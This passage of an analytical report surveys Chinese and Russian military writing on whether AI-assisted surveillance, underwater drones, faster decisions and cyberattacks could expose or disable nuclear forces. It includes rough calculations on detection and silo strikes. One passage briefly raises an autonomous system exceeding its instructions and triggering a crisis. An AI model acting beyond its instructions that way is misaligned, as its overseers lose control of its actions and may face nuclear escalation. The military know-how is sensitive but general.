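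The *PLA Daily* commentary also warns that an adversary who knows how an AI model weighs information can deliberately show or hide things to mislead it. China Brief reports this as a danger to the software that supports nuclear decisions, but it applies equally to software that hunts launchers, which gives China some reason to be less alarmed about its missiles being found.

### The Chinese case against the threat

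Jia Zifang and Wang Dong reject most of this in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on War*, published in *The Journal of International Studies* in 2020. In the passages that Su and Yuan translate, they accept that AI can in theory improve surveillance of another great power's nuclear weapons, but think it is not so simple in practice. They argue that better surveillance would still not fundamentally change how many weapons survive. They also expect AI to have little effect on the ability of Chinese missiles to get past US defences, whereas Ding, Jiang and Han all see a danger. They conclude that AI is changing conventional war but leaves nuclear stability between the great powers essentially unchanged.

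China Brief reports more specific objections to the drone threat from the same journal and year. It doesn't name an author, but they almost certainly come from Jia and Wang's article. Drones with conventional payloads can't do much damage to a reinforced silo, and they have a shorter range than ballistic missiles. Geography also limits them, because launchers may shelter in mountain caves and other remote places, and submarines have whole oceans to hide in.

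The point about silos is hard to dispute, because they have always been relatively easy to find. AI might help an attacker work out which of them hold missiles, but otherwise the main danger to them is accurate nuclear warheads, as it was decades ago.

The limited range of drones seems to protect China's missiles less than it did in 2020. In June 2025, Ukraine hit Russian bombers with short-range drones that it had smuggled into Russia in lorries, which shows that an attacker can sometimes launch from nearby. The raid provides little evidence about launchers in caves, because the bombers were standing in the open at known airfields. Smuggling in enough drones to cover more than a hundred Chinese launchers would also be harder, and the discovery of a single lorry could expose the whole operation.

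The terrain argument applies mainly to launchers that have already left their bases. A surprise attack could hit launchers still in their garages, but AI would add little to that threat, since US intelligence presumably knows where the garages are.

Cai Cuihong and Dai Liting (2022) also object that reconnaissance, targeting and early warning against nuclear weapons still suffer from limited data and difficulties in analysing it. Training a model to recognise camouflaged missile launchers takes many example images, which the Rocket Force doesn't publish. RAND likewise thought in 2018 that one could make a technical case that even advanced AI would struggle with the shortage of data. Cai and Dai expect enough weapons to survive a nuclear or conventional first strike to break through missile defences and do unacceptable damage, which they say leaves no major country with a motive to strike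 first.

Ding and Jiang take their classification of theories of stability from Cai and Dai's article, but when they discuss first strikes they don't answer its claim that China's forces would survive. The two pairs probably disagree partly because they start from different questions. Ding and Jiang ask whether AI favours the attacker or the defender, and it is hard to deny that better surveillance favours the attacker. Cai and Dai ask whether the advantage is big enough to change what a government would do. Neither pair estimates how many launchers the United States could follow at once, though such an estimate would do more than anything else to settle the matter.

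The doubters also limited their claims, Jia and Wang to the present and the foreseeable future, and Cai and Dai to the short term. The pessimists could therefore turn out to be right once there are more satellites and better training data, even if the doubters judged the technology of 2020 or 2022 correctly.

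## How do Chinese writers think AI could expose their submarines?

China built missile submarines partly because some of its senior officers doubted that its land-based missiles would survive a first strike, according to *Tides of Change* (2018), a study of the programme by Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment. Chinese writers have since raised many concerns about the submarines too, mostly about noise and geography. Only some of the texts are about AI.

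### How a submarine is found

Passive sonar detects the noise of a submarine's pumps, gears and propeller. Above a certain speed the propeller also creates bubbles that collapse loudly, an effect called cavitation. Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo. It works even against a silent boat but gives away the hunter's position.

Navies fix underwater microphones to the seabed and tow them behind ships. Patrol aircraft drop sonobuoys, floating microphones that radio back what they pick up, and carry magnetic sensors that can detect a steel hull at short range. Satellites can detect submarines in harbour or on the surface, which at least shows when one has left. Underwater drones can carry small sonars into water that is too shallow or too well defended for a crewed submarine.

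A passive listener detects a boat when

*source level* − *transmission loss* > *background noise* − *array gain* + *detection threshold*

with everything in decibels. The source level is how loud the boat is, the transmission loss is how much the sound fades on the way, and the array gain is what the listener wins by combining many microphones. Better software mostly lowers the detection threshold, the margin by which a sound has to stand out before anyone recognises it. A machine-learning system might learn the tones of one class of submarine and pick them out of the din of merchant ships and whales.

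If sound spreads evenly in all directions, every 6 decibels gained this way doubles the range. Ten times the range takes 20 decibels, which means recognising a signal a hundred times weaker. The earliest of China's current boats are estimated to be a hundred times as loud as the quietest US and Russian ones. If that estimate refers to sound power, then by the same arithmetic the same microphone could detect them ten times as far away.

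AI could also combine data from different sensors. A faint signal from a seabed microphone and another from a sonobuoy half an hour later mean little separately, but if one submarine could have travelled between the two points in that time, together they may be its track. Following a submarine with a drone is harder, because radio barely works underwater and the drone's operators can't help. When the drone loses contact, its own software has to estimate which way the submarine turned.

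### Few boats, noisy boats and narrow exits

Long before the debate over AI, Wu Riqiang concluded in *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces* (2011) that China's missile submarines, the Type 094 class, were noisy and vulnerable even in shallow water. He argued that China urgently needed to make them quieter.

Zhao thinks Wu may have underestimated how easily the boat can be heard. Wu compared the boat with the background noise on the shallow northern shelf of the South China Sea, which is usually much louder than the deep ocean, so a listener in deep water would hear the boat from farther away. He also assumed that it travels at 4 to 8 knots, but some Chinese experts put the usual patrol speed at 15 or 16 knots, well above the 8 to 10 knots at which cavitation starts. Zhao expects later boats to be quieter than the first, though the large missile compartment and the many openings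 in the casing limit how much the navy can improve the design.

Geography adds to the problem because Chinese submarines can reach the open Pacific only by passing through the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the northern Philippines. The United States and its partners closely watch the few usable gaps. In January 2018, Japan reportedly detected a submerged Chinese attack submarine, a type that hunts ships and other submarines, near the disputed Senkaku or Diaoyu Islands. Zhao reports that this submarine's class may be about as noisy as the Type 094.

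When Zhao wrote, China's submarine-launched missiles had a range of 7,200 kilometres, so a submarine had to get past the islands to threaten the US mainland. China has since introduced a longer-range missile, the JL-3, so its submarines have less need to make that passage and can stay nearer home under the protection of ships and aircraft, much as Soviet submarines did. But the South China Sea is far more crowded than the Soviet patrol areas were. Its shipping noise and layers of warm and salty water help Chinese submarines hide, but also help the American attack submarines hunting them.

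In the past, a shortage of American attack submarines helped protect China's missile submarines. Zhao cites an American rule of thumb from the Cold War that a navy needs five attack submarines to keep one enemy missile submarine under watch, allowing for transit, training and repairs. If China kept one to three missile submarines at sea, the United States would need five to fifteen attack submarines for this task alone, out of a fleet that it was then struggling to hold at 48. It would also have to start following each Chinese submarine as it left port, because finding one already at sea is much harder.

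That protection could get stronger if China builds more nuclear-powered submarines, because American forces would have more boats to follow. *A Super-AIP Submarine Under the Bayi Flag* (Ming 2026), a pseudonymous article in the Chinese naval magazine *Shipborne Weapons* translated by the US Naval War College, quotes a submarine commander on a shift towards "nuclear" boats, apparently meaning nuclear-powered ones. Wu doubts that American forces could easily tell a missile submarine from an attack submarine underwater. He sees a danger in this, since a navy hunting attack submarines might sink a missile submarine by mistake. China would then face the same dilemma over its no-first-use pledge as after a conventional strike on its launchers. Zhao points out that relaxing the pledge wouldn't necessarily help, because it would give an enemy a stronger reason to hunt the boats.

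### Cheap hunters

Drones could end the shortage of craft for hunting submarines. The Chinese concerns that Zhao collected in 2018 are about unmanned vessels in general and hardly involve AI. Chinese analysts had noticed that a 2004 US Navy plan listed holding submarines "at risk" as a task for underwater drones, which would monitor every submarine that left a port or passed through a strait. In 2009 RAND researchers considered the example of Jianggezhuang, a Chinese base on the Yellow Sea. They concluded that a drone moving at half a knot could form an effective barrier outside the base even if it detected submarines only within an eighth of a nautical mile, or about 230 metres.

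The US military also built the *Sea Hunter*, an unmanned surface vessel for trailing submarines, with a reported range of 10,000 nautical miles at 12 knots. At that speed, it could travel for nearly five weeks and easily keep up with a submarine on a slow patrol. Even so, Zhao found that most Chinese experts did not expect drones to inherently favour the side hunting submarines. They thought the outcome would depend on which side invested more in drones and used them better.

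The clearest Chinese text on AI and submarines appeared in the journal *Theory and Practice of International Relations* in December 2024. According to China Brief, it argues that AI and remote sensing would let drones wait in the straits that missile submarines have to use, recognise a boat as it passed, and then follow it continuously or keep it out of certain waters. The drones are fairly cheap, so a navy could buy a lot of them. The author, at the University of International Relations in Beijing, says Chinese researchers are studying the question because China has fewer missile submarines than other nuclear powers, and they perform worse.

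China's official science newspaper, Science and Technology Daily (2025), discussed similar topics for a wider readership after the US Navy received a very large underwater drone, the Orca, in November 2024. It describes drones that map the seabed, adjust their route to currents and temperature, and decide which intelligence to send home first. It also says that Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered drone, learned to evade anti-submarine nets in millions of simulated contests. Outsiders can hardly check that claim, so the article is better evidence of what Chinese readers are being told about AI than of what the drones can do.

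The Chinese writers are right that the United States is interested in such systems. *Rewriting the Rules of Submarine Stealth* (2024) reports that Australia, Britain and the United States want to develop sensor networks that use AI analysis to find submarines, as part of their AUKUS defence pact.

### Is there too much sea to cover?

China Brief reports the main Chinese objection, that nobody could deploy enough underwater drones to cover the sea. This objection apparently also comes from Jia and Wang, the sceptics of 2020.

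Jia and Wang accept that AI can help find submarines. They describe a US exercise in October 2017 in which sonobuoys passed their signals to an MQ-9 drone, which relayed them to a ground station. An algorithm there worked out a search plan and sent it back to the drone. They believe such a system could patrol a wider area than a crewed aircraft, faster and with fewer interruptions. Their doubt is about scale, which simple arithmetic can test.

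According to Zhao, the central and southern parts of the South China Sea are more than 1,000 kilometres from Hainan, the island where China has its main southern submarine base. A square 1,000 kilometres on each side covers a million square kilometres, less than a third of the sea. The table compares the detection range from the RAND example with one ten times as long, which would require the 20-decibel improvement if the drones only listen. The last row assumes that 1,000 drones are scattered at random and barely move while a submarine travels among them at 5 knots.

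| | Detection at 230 m | Detection at 2.3 km |
|---|---|---|
| Drones needed to watch the whole square at once | about 5.9 million | about 59,000 |
| Drones needed to close a line 100 km long | about 216 | about 22 |
| Chance per day that the submarine passes within range of one of 1,000 drones | about 10% | about 64% |

Jia and Wang are right that watching the whole sea is impractical. Nobody is going to build 5.9 million underwater drones, and even 59,000 would be an enormous fleet to keep charged and repaired. A drone that happens to detect a submarine also can't track it. The drone drifts at half a knot and the submarine may be moving at 5 knots, so the drone has to surface, or send up a buoy, and call for something faster. By the time help arrives, the submarine may be many kilometres away.

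A few hundred drones might be enough to form a line across a strait even at the shorter range, and a few dozen would be enough at the longer one. The 2024 article's argument was about straits, so Jia and Wang's objection doesn't really answer it. Mass production would make such a line affordable, and better signal processing would let it work with far fewer drones.

With the longer-range missile, a submarine can stay in the South China Sea and doesn't need to cross the island chain. It still has to leave port, and a harbour mouth is the easiest place to watch, but it is also where China is best able to clear drones away. In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel seized a US underwater drone in the South China Sea despite protests from the American ship operating it. Some Chinese analysts later argued that the seizure was meant to protect missile submarines.

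The calculation leaves out many factors. Detection range changes with depth, season and the submarine's speed, and real drones would break down, drift and raise false alarms over fishing boats. A submarine's crew might also know roughly where the line of drones is and try to cross it beneath a noisy merchant ship.

### What Chinese naval officers believe already

In November 2023, three PLA Navy officers gave a much bleaker account of undersea surveillance in *Military Art*, an internal journal of the Academy of Military Science, though they weren't writing about American AI. The lead author, Senior Captain Zhang Ning, teaches at the Naval University of Engineering. In *Exposed Undersea*, Martinson, who studies the Chinese navy at the US Naval War College, analyses the article and gives it weight because such authors have access to classified intelligence and can be franker in an internal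 journal than in public.

Zhang and his colleagues describe a US network of seabed sensors, drones, surveillance ships, aircraft and satellites. They think the chance that it detects a Chinese submarine leaving port is "extremely high", and the chance of detection and interception in China's near seas "fairly high". They conclude that the network weakens China's undersea nuclear deterrent. They give no figures for these chances, and both estimates apply to submarines in general during peacetime. A submarine on a wartime patrol, protected by Chinese ships and aircraft, might have a better chance of avoiding detection and interception.

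The officers also believe that the Americans are collecting data to make the sea transparent to the United States but not to China. US survey ships record currents, temperature, salinity and depth, and US submarines follow Chinese surface ships to record the sounds they make. A machine-learning system would need this kind of data, although in Martinson's account the officers mention AI only as something China should use.

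The officers' view of surveillance coverage is close to Jia and Wang's. The East and South China Seas are large and complicated, and the officers think the US Navy lacks the forces to watch everywhere all the time. Chinese pressure has also made it harder for American ships and aircraft to operate near the coast. Because the officers are otherwise so pessimistic, their agreement supports the sceptics more than another university article would.

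The officers mainly propose attacking the US surveillance network. They want China to put more effort into countermeasures than into hiding, and they regard the American command information network as the surveillance network's weakest point. They suggest blowing up seabed sensors, dragging them away or jamming them with sound, and building drones that can find and damage them. Fishing boats and the maritime militia would help. Ships could trail nets or other gear to obstruct US surveillance vessels, and aircraft could cut the links between sonobuoys and the planes that dropped them. The officers also propose strikes on reconnaissance and communications satellites. AI would help find, identify and destroy parts of the network.

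These attacks are meant for a "key opportunity", which leaves open whether they would come before or after a war starts. Martinson stresses that they are recommendations, which the navy may not adopt. Less violent proposals include hiding in bad weather or beneath layers of water that bend sound, avoiding watched areas, and using merchant ships as cover.

The plan depends on first finding small, quiet drones, and other PLA authors doubt that China is good at that. In an internal journal article on the US Marine Corps, which the Naval War College translated in July 2026, Yue Zhiqiang, Wang Li and Li Jinqiao list detecting unmanned systems with faint signatures among China's weaknesses. They call for more underwater drones and for weapons placed on the seabed in advance. They are writing about coastal and naval warfare in general, and address the safety of missile submarines indirectly at most.

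### The same methods against American boats

Chinese writers who fear that drones could expose China's submarines also want China to have drones of its own. In China Brief's summary of the December 2024 article, China's navy buys cheap drones in large numbers and posts them in the straits. The United States has more reason than China to fear a breakthrough in finding submarines, because it keeps many more of its nuclear weapons at sea. The article therefore describes both a weakness and an opportunity for China.

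A Chinese engineering study of August 2025 is almost entirely aspirational. Stephen Chen of the South China Morning Post reports that Meng Hao, of the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, and his colleagues described an AI system for hunting even the quietest submarines. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) cites a reported detection rate of 95% and raises the possibility that the claim is psychological warfare. The institute could also be promoting its own work, since it designs helicopters, which are widely used to hunt submarines. A detection rate means little without knowing the size of the area searched and how noisy the submarine was.

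Drones can also protect submarines. Zhao describes Chinese proposals for large drones that imitate a missile submarine's sound to lure hunters away, and for small scouts that would warn a submarine of an approaching enemy. He adds that a crowd of drones around a submarine might reveal its rough location. In 2017 Chinese state media announced a plan to spend more than 2 billion renminbi (about $300 million) over five years on an underwater surveillance network in the East and South China Seas. The network could help keep American attack submarines away from Chinese submarines.

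American missile submarines are harder to find than China's. They don't have to pass through straits that China controls, and they can hide in much larger oceans, where a hunter would need far more drones. They are also quieter, so any Chinese officer who believed Meng's results against the quietest submarines would have to expect a similar American system to do even better against China's.

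## Why do Chinese writers fear for warning time and command networks?

Even a launcher or submarine that survives an attack needs an order before it can fire. Saalman, drawing on a report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US research body, writes that Chinese orders would most likely go directly from the Central Military Commission in Beijing to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional campaigns.

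Kania (2019) describes China's nuclear command links in *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*. The Rocket Force has its own network of radio, fibre-optic cable and satellites for its nuclear units, with backup routes. Submarines receive very-low-frequency radio from at least two main stations, whose enormous aerials are hard to hide. Kania thinks that in all likelihood only Xi Jinping could authorise a nuclear attack, and that he is unlikely to delegate this power. Central control makes an accidental launch less likely, but it also means that an enemy could prevent the launch of many missiles by isolating a few people in Beijing.

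Suppose ten launchers survive an attack, and an order has an 80% chance of reaching each of them. If the links fail independently, the chance that no launcher receives the order is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If every order depends on one shared link with the same 80% chance of working, the chance that no launcher receives it is one in five. An attacker may therefore gain more from breaking the shared link than from finding and destroying several more launchers.

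Leaders also need time to judge a warning. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and China needs a hypothetical 20 minutes to detect it, confirm the detection, pass on an order and launch, leaders have ten minutes to decide. Kania reports that Chinese military academics worry about missing a real attack. The Chinese military seems less concerned than its American and Russian counterparts about false alarms, and has less experience of them.

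### Ninety seconds

Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making time from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. The *New York Times* reported their claim in November 2026, and Stanciuc (2026) relates it in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) gives a fuller quotation, which attributes the reduction to "AI and other technologies". *中620枚核彈頭難保？* (2026), from World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper published in the United States, calls the case hypothetical.

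These accounts omit the researchers' names, the paper's title and the basis for the 90-second figure. A few Chinese-language web searches didn't turn up the paper. A paper by two of the academy's researchers is also a less authoritative statement of the academy's views than its *Science of Military Strategy*. Because their method is unknown, the figure is better evidence of what the researchers fear than of what American commanders could do.

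It isn't clear which decision they were timing. The French technology site Clubic says the time is saved before the launch order, while leaders are still gathering and assessing information. That reading seems to rest on comments by Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. He told the *Times* that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to fire.

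The researchers may have based their baseline on the time a president would have to respond to an incoming attack, since a missile takes roughly 15 minutes to reach the United States from a submarine and 30 from another continent. If so, the figure has little to do with a planned American first strike, which could follow weeks of secret deliberation. A faster assessment might even be reassuring, because a president who understood a warning after 90 seconds would have between 13 and 28 minutes left to think.

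Faster decisions would matter more against a launcher that is visible only briefly. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the *Times* that China fears AI would let the United States strike any weapon as soon as it left its hiding place or began to move. The table shows the area, in square kilometres, that a launcher moving at 50 kilometres an hour could reach by the time a weapon arrives, assuming nobody updates the weapon's course on the way.

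| Time to decide | Ballistic missile, 30 minutes away | Submarine's missile, 10 minutes away | Drone, 1 minute away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | about 7,900 | about 3,500 | about 2,100 |
| 15 minutes | about 4,400 | about 1,400 | about 560 |
| 90 seconds | about 2,200 | about 290 | about 14 |

Cutting the decision time from 15 minutes to 90 seconds only halves the area a mobile launcher could reach before a missile half an hour away arrives. For a nearby drone, the area shrinks to about a fortieth. Faster decisions would therefore endanger Chinese launchers mainly if the United States also had weapons waiting close to them. They wouldn't help it find a launcher or submarine it had lost, or make silos easier to locate, since silos don't move.

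A president wouldn't decide about each launcher separately. Once a president had approved a disarming strike, the important delay would be the time crews and software needed to send new positions to the weapons. AI might well shorten that delay, but the delay is part of targeting, and the 90 seconds may not refer to it.

The Bulgarian news site Actualno (2026) reports that the Academy researchers are concerned about rivals having less time to react. This makes sense in a crisis where each side responds to the other's moves. If the United States decided to attack on seeing Chinese launchers leave their garages, the launchers could drive 25 kilometres before anyone fired if the decision took 30 minutes, but just over one kilometre if it took 90 seconds. Once American missiles are in the air, however, China's warning time depends on their flight time and on China's own sensors, not on how long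 Washington took to decide.

Similar figures circulate about conventional war. Ding and Jiang cite the reduction from 20 minutes to 20 seconds in a passage on the pace of battle, where they argue that commanders may hand some decisions to AI to keep up. *Armata SUA trece la nivelul următor* (Moise, 2026) describes a US Air Force test from autumn 2025 in which people took about 19 minutes to draw up plans for problems such as redirecting aircraft from a damaged base. The software was up to 90% faster, which would mean just under two minutes. The test has no known connection to the Chinese paper, and the officer in charge said none of the software was ready for operational use. Drawing up such plans is also a much smaller task than deciding whether to start a nuclear war.

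The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* reports that US Air Force and Space Force officials hope AI will shorten decision cycles and help orders get through, but insist that a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* predicts that AI will be used first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. It lists the erosion of assured second-strike capability among the dangers, so the Chinese concern has some American support.

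Ding and Jiang doubt the promise of human control, arguing that people under time pressure tend to accept a machine's output without checking it and assume that an older system's safety checks still apply in a new one. Their example is Lavender, an Israeli system for selecting bombing targets in Gaza, whose operators said they added almost nothing beyond their approval. A similar habit in Washington could lead to a nuclear launch by mistake. Hiding launchers better wouldn't prevent this, because American leaders would be acting on a mistaken belief about an attack.

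### Attacks on the command network

A cyberattack might prevent missiles from being launched without the attacker having to find them. China Brief reports that Chinese analysts expect AI to make such attacks easier, because software agents could search large amounts of data for weaknesses in a nuclear system, and malicious code could rewrite itself to avoid detection.

In October 2021, authors at the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA university, wrote in the journal *Information Security and Communications Privacy* that AI-assisted attacks could "paralyse" nuclear weapons systems very quickly. The victim would have little time to detect the attack, issue a warning and work out who was responsible. They thought this could increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons in a crisis, especially for a country that kept its forces ready to launch on warning.

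The pressure to use nuclear weapons early comes from partial failure, because a state whose systems had stopped working completely couldn't fire. Suppose half the links to the launch units failed during a crisis and nobody could tell whether the cause was a fault, a spy's intrusion or the first stage of a disarming strike. Leaders who waited to find out might lose the remaining links.

Firing at that point would also break China's no-first-use pledge. In China Brief's summary, the argument is about nuclear states in general, so it doesn't describe what China would do. It may help explain why reported Chinese moves towards launch on warning could make a cyberattack more dangerous for both sides.

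Some Chinese writers also worry that terrorists or other third parties could use "smart intrusions" to set nuclear states against each other. By September 2026 experts were discussing attacks that nobody had ordered. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports on papers by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Jiang. Sisson warned that an autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions, and that the country under attack might struggle to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. The two governments could have only minutes to decide. Tracing the attack to an American computer would not show whether Washington intended it.

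In a November 2020 text, other Chinese authors cite the Bush and Obama administrations' efforts to sabotage North Korea's nuclear weapons programme with cyberattacks as an indication of what China might face. The comparison supports the claim that Washington is willing to try such attacks. It is weaker evidence about whether they would work against China, or about the role of AI, because the reported operations came before the recent advances in AI.

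Sabotaging a weapons programme also differs from disabling a command network in wartime. Engineers whose test fails can find the fault and try again, and North Korea still built its weapons. An attacker who wants to stop retaliation has to disable the network at a chosen moment and keep it disabled. If the defender discovers the intrusion a month early and repairs the damage, the attacker may have no other way in.

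Isolation makes China's nuclear command network harder to attack. In 2019 Kania knew of no nuclear units connected to the command platform that links the Rocket Force with the other services. AI can't examine software it can't reach, so an attacker would probably still need a spy, a corrupted supplier or a careless technician to get in. However, Kania also found signs that nuclear and conventional forces depend on some of the same communications and surveillance systems. An American attack meant to disrupt a conventional missile campaign could therefore damage nuclear command by accident, and Beijing might not believe the damage was accidental.

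AI can help the defender too. Chinese writers expect it to search networks for weaknesses and breaches on its own, and to recognise intruders who have long been hidden in a system. Some foresee a race in which each side keeps looking for flaws in the other's nuclear systems while repairing its own. The defender has the advantage that it can inspect all of its own software. But a military network may have to stay in service while engineers repair it, and an attacker may need only one flaw they missed.

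### False data in China's own systems

Chinese writers also worry about their own side's AI. In a 2026 study, two PLA institutes warned that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command, according to Clubic. World Journal describes the feared result as a catastrophic misjudgement in nuclear decision-making. Neither account names the institutes or says whether they tested a system.

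Amplification could occur when two warning systems rely on the same AI assessment. If each system independently raises a false alarm once in 100 days, both will do so on the same day only once in 10,000 days, so a commander has good reason to take a double alarm seriously. But if both rely on the same AI assessment of the same forged signal, they can raise the alarm together once in 100 days, and the second alarm will seem to confirm the first without adding any evidence.

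The press coverage makes it hard to tell how seriously Beijing takes the risk of false data. La Nouvelle Tribune mentions the institutes' study, then reports that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers "these risks" an important factor in Chinese calculations. But World Journal quotes Sun at greater length, and there he is discussing American reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defences that could weaken China's ability to retaliate. His remark is therefore poor evidence that officials worry about false data.

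Earlier Chinese texts give more detail about how a system could go wrong. One observer cited by China Brief says good training data is scarce, especially in the nuclear field. Real nuclear attacks have been too rare to provide much. The 2021 journal article also discusses deepfakes, AI-made video or audio that imitates real people. Someone could fabricate a conversation between senior leaders and let another country's intelligence service obtain it. Ding and Jiang describe forged radar signals, jammed orders and misleading sensor data, though their main concern is how these might deceive American systems.

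An adversary could exploit such weaknesses to create a false alarm and provoke a reaction, or to teach the software to ignore the signs of a real attack. The second should worry Chinese officers more if Kania is right that they fear missing an attack. That fear also gives them a reason to make their warning software very sensitive, which would produce more false alarms. China's practice of storing most warheads away from its missiles has made false alarms less dangerous, because crews can't fire a warhead that is still in storage.

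The United States has a similar problem with AI-generated intelligence. Campbell (2026), in *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, relays CNN's report that US forces nearly attacked a Chinese ship they believed was carrying nuclear weapon parts.

Other Chinese authors expect AI to make warning more reliable. A 2021 article in the *Journal of Intelligence* says AI could quickly screen incoming data and separate real warnings from false ones, which would give overwhelmed commanders more time. Zhang Dongdong, who fears AI could make disarming strikes easier, also thinks it could reduce misjudgement by improving early warning.

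How much this would help depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose that on a given day in a crisis the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000, and that a warning system detects 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm on 1% of quiet days. An alarm would then be real only about 9% of the time. If AI cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%, an alarm would be real about half the time, which is much better but still a terrible basis for launching nuclear missiles. The calculation also leaves out deception. An adversary could plant a false signal when Chinese leaders were most likely to believe it.

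Ding and Jiang recommend better warning and command systems for China because they would allow more time for decisions and reduce hasty mistakes. They don't see the same benefit for the United States, where they regard AI in nuclear command mainly as a source of escalation. But better American warning could also protect China from an attack launched in error. Treating the two countries differently is easier to defend if Ding and Jiang expect Washington to use the extra speed to hunt missiles, but they can't infer that from faster processing alone.

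## How do Russian military writers describe a US disarming strike?

Russian officers and politicians also write about losing their deterrent, even though Russia has about seven times as many warheads as China and can launch its silo and submarine missiles within minutes. They often start from the American air campaigns against Iraq and Yugoslavia. In a chapter for the Carnegie Moscow Center (2017), Alexei Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov describe a large body of military writing about a hypothetical campaign of this kind against Russia, with days or weeks of non-nuclear air and missile strikes. Dvorkin is a retired general who once headed the defence ministry's research institute for the missile forces.

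Russian military writers call a US disarming strike "air-space war". Arbatov and his co-authors complain that nobody has properly defined the term. Official documents repeatedly refer to "means of air-space attack" without explaining whether these are cruise missiles, ballistic missiles or weapons that don't exist yet. The theorists also leave open the most important question, whether the war would be nuclear.

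American work on "prompt global strike" seemed to lend some support to the idea of a disarming strike. The United States wanted a conventional weapon that could hit a target anywhere on Earth within about an hour. One glider flew 3,800 kilometres in a successful test in 2011, but its next test failed when the booster malfunctioned. Another was tested twice and flew for less than three minutes each time. By 2017 the Pentagon had announced no plans to deploy the more successful design. Cruise missiles are much slower, but the United States already had thousands of them.

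Russian leaders also began to warn of a disarming strike. In 2015 Putin told a conference that a strategy for a disarming first strike already existed, and that it included long-range conventional weapons. Dmitry Rogozin, then a deputy prime minister, claimed that such weapons could destroy 90% of Russia's strategic forces in several hours. Pavel Sozinov, chief designer at Almaz-Antey, warned that the United States would soon have 6,500 to 7,000 cruise missiles it could use against Russia. His company makes air-defence systems, and air-space defence was the largest item in the Russian arms programme announced in 2011, at about a fifth of the total.

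Arbatov and his co-authors suspect that the armed forces and the arms industry welcomed a frightening new threat after the Cold War left them without a worthy opponent. They think the United States has neither the weapons nor the plans for a non-nuclear war of this kind. Kaushal and Dolzikova (2025) take the fear more seriously in *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine*, a study for the British think tank RUSI. They argue that the fear was old but became much more acute from about 2017, as Russian planners considered precision weapons, missile defences and low-yield American nuclear weapons together.

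### Fourteen missiles for one silo

Some Russian specialists, including staff of defence ministry institutes, think conventional weapons couldn't disarm Russia. According to calculations in one such article, reported by Arbatov and his co-authors, an attacker would need 14 cruise missiles accurate to 5 metres, or 35 accurate to 8 metres, to be 95% sure of destroying a single silo. (Half the missiles land within the stated distance of the target.) The missile field at Tatishchevo, which is within reach of ships in the Black Sea, had about 90 silos. Attacking them all with 35 missiles each would take 3,150 missiles.

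Even that would probably leave some silos intact. If each of the 90 silos had a 5% chance of surviving, four or five would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be about 1%.

The article's figures are very sensitive to accuracy. If the misses scatter in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the number of missiles needed for 95% confidence is

*n* ≈ 4.3 (*c*/*r*)²

where *c* is the accuracy and *r* is how close a warhead must land to destroy the silo. Fourteen missiles at 5 metres imply that *r* is about 2.8 metres, so the warhead more or less has to hit the lid. The same *r* gives about 36 missiles at 8 metres, close to the article's figure. At 2.5 metres the number falls to four, and Tatishchevo would need 360 missiles instead of 3,150. At 1 metre a single missile would do. Better guidance in the last seconds of flight could therefore undo much of this reassurance, at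 least for silos within range.

The doubters also raise objections that would apply even if the missiles were accurate. They say Russia could jam the missiles' guidance. The attacker would have to check the damage and strike again, which would take more than a day. The attacker would also have to assemble ships and aircraft beforehand, and Russia would notice the buildup and put its forces on alert. Missiles fired from different places would arrive at different times, so Russia could launch some of its own after the first explosions.

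Range and timing look like stronger objections to the feasibility of a disarming strike than the size of the American stockpile. Arbatov and his co-authors count roughly 5,700 cruise missiles on US ships and submarines. The FAS estimates that Russia now has 126 silos, and firing 14 missiles at each would take 1,764. The US has enough missiles for that in principle, although its warships also need their launch tubes for air defence. But many Russian missile fields are out of range of cruise missiles fired from the sea. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour also takes more than an hour to cover 1,000 kilometres. It flies low and is hard to see on radar, so Russia might not get the whole hour as warning.

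Arbatov and his co-authors suggest why the leadership worries anyway. If Russia answered a conventional attack with a massive nuclear strike, the United States would respond with one of its own. Russian leaders may therefore doubt that Washington would believe such a threat, and fear that it would feel free to destroy Russian launchers with conventional weapons. Unlike China, Russia has not pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, but its leaders could still face a similar choice between escalating and losing more of their forces.

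### Launchers in garages and submarines in port

Silos are the hardest targets. Arbatov and his co-authors say that an attacker with enough range and good targeting could put others out of action relatively easily: early-warning radars, bombers at airfields, submarines at their bases, command centres that aren't deeply buried, and the light shelters in which mobile launchers park. Firing two cruise missiles at each of Russia's 198 mobile launchers would take about 400 missiles, less than a quarter of the number needed for the silos, so the launchers are among the easier targets until they leave their shelters.

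Mobile missile crews could escape a strike by driving away in time. In a crisis, they could change position often and the army could put out decoys, which would make ballistic missiles a poor weapon against them. Two retired colonels, G. Vokin and M. Makarov, wrote in *Military Thought* in 2020 that ballistic missiles suit stationary targets with known coordinates, and that mobile targets at long range are very difficult to hit. They were discussing what Russia's own future weapons should be able to do, but the same problem applies to American missiles.

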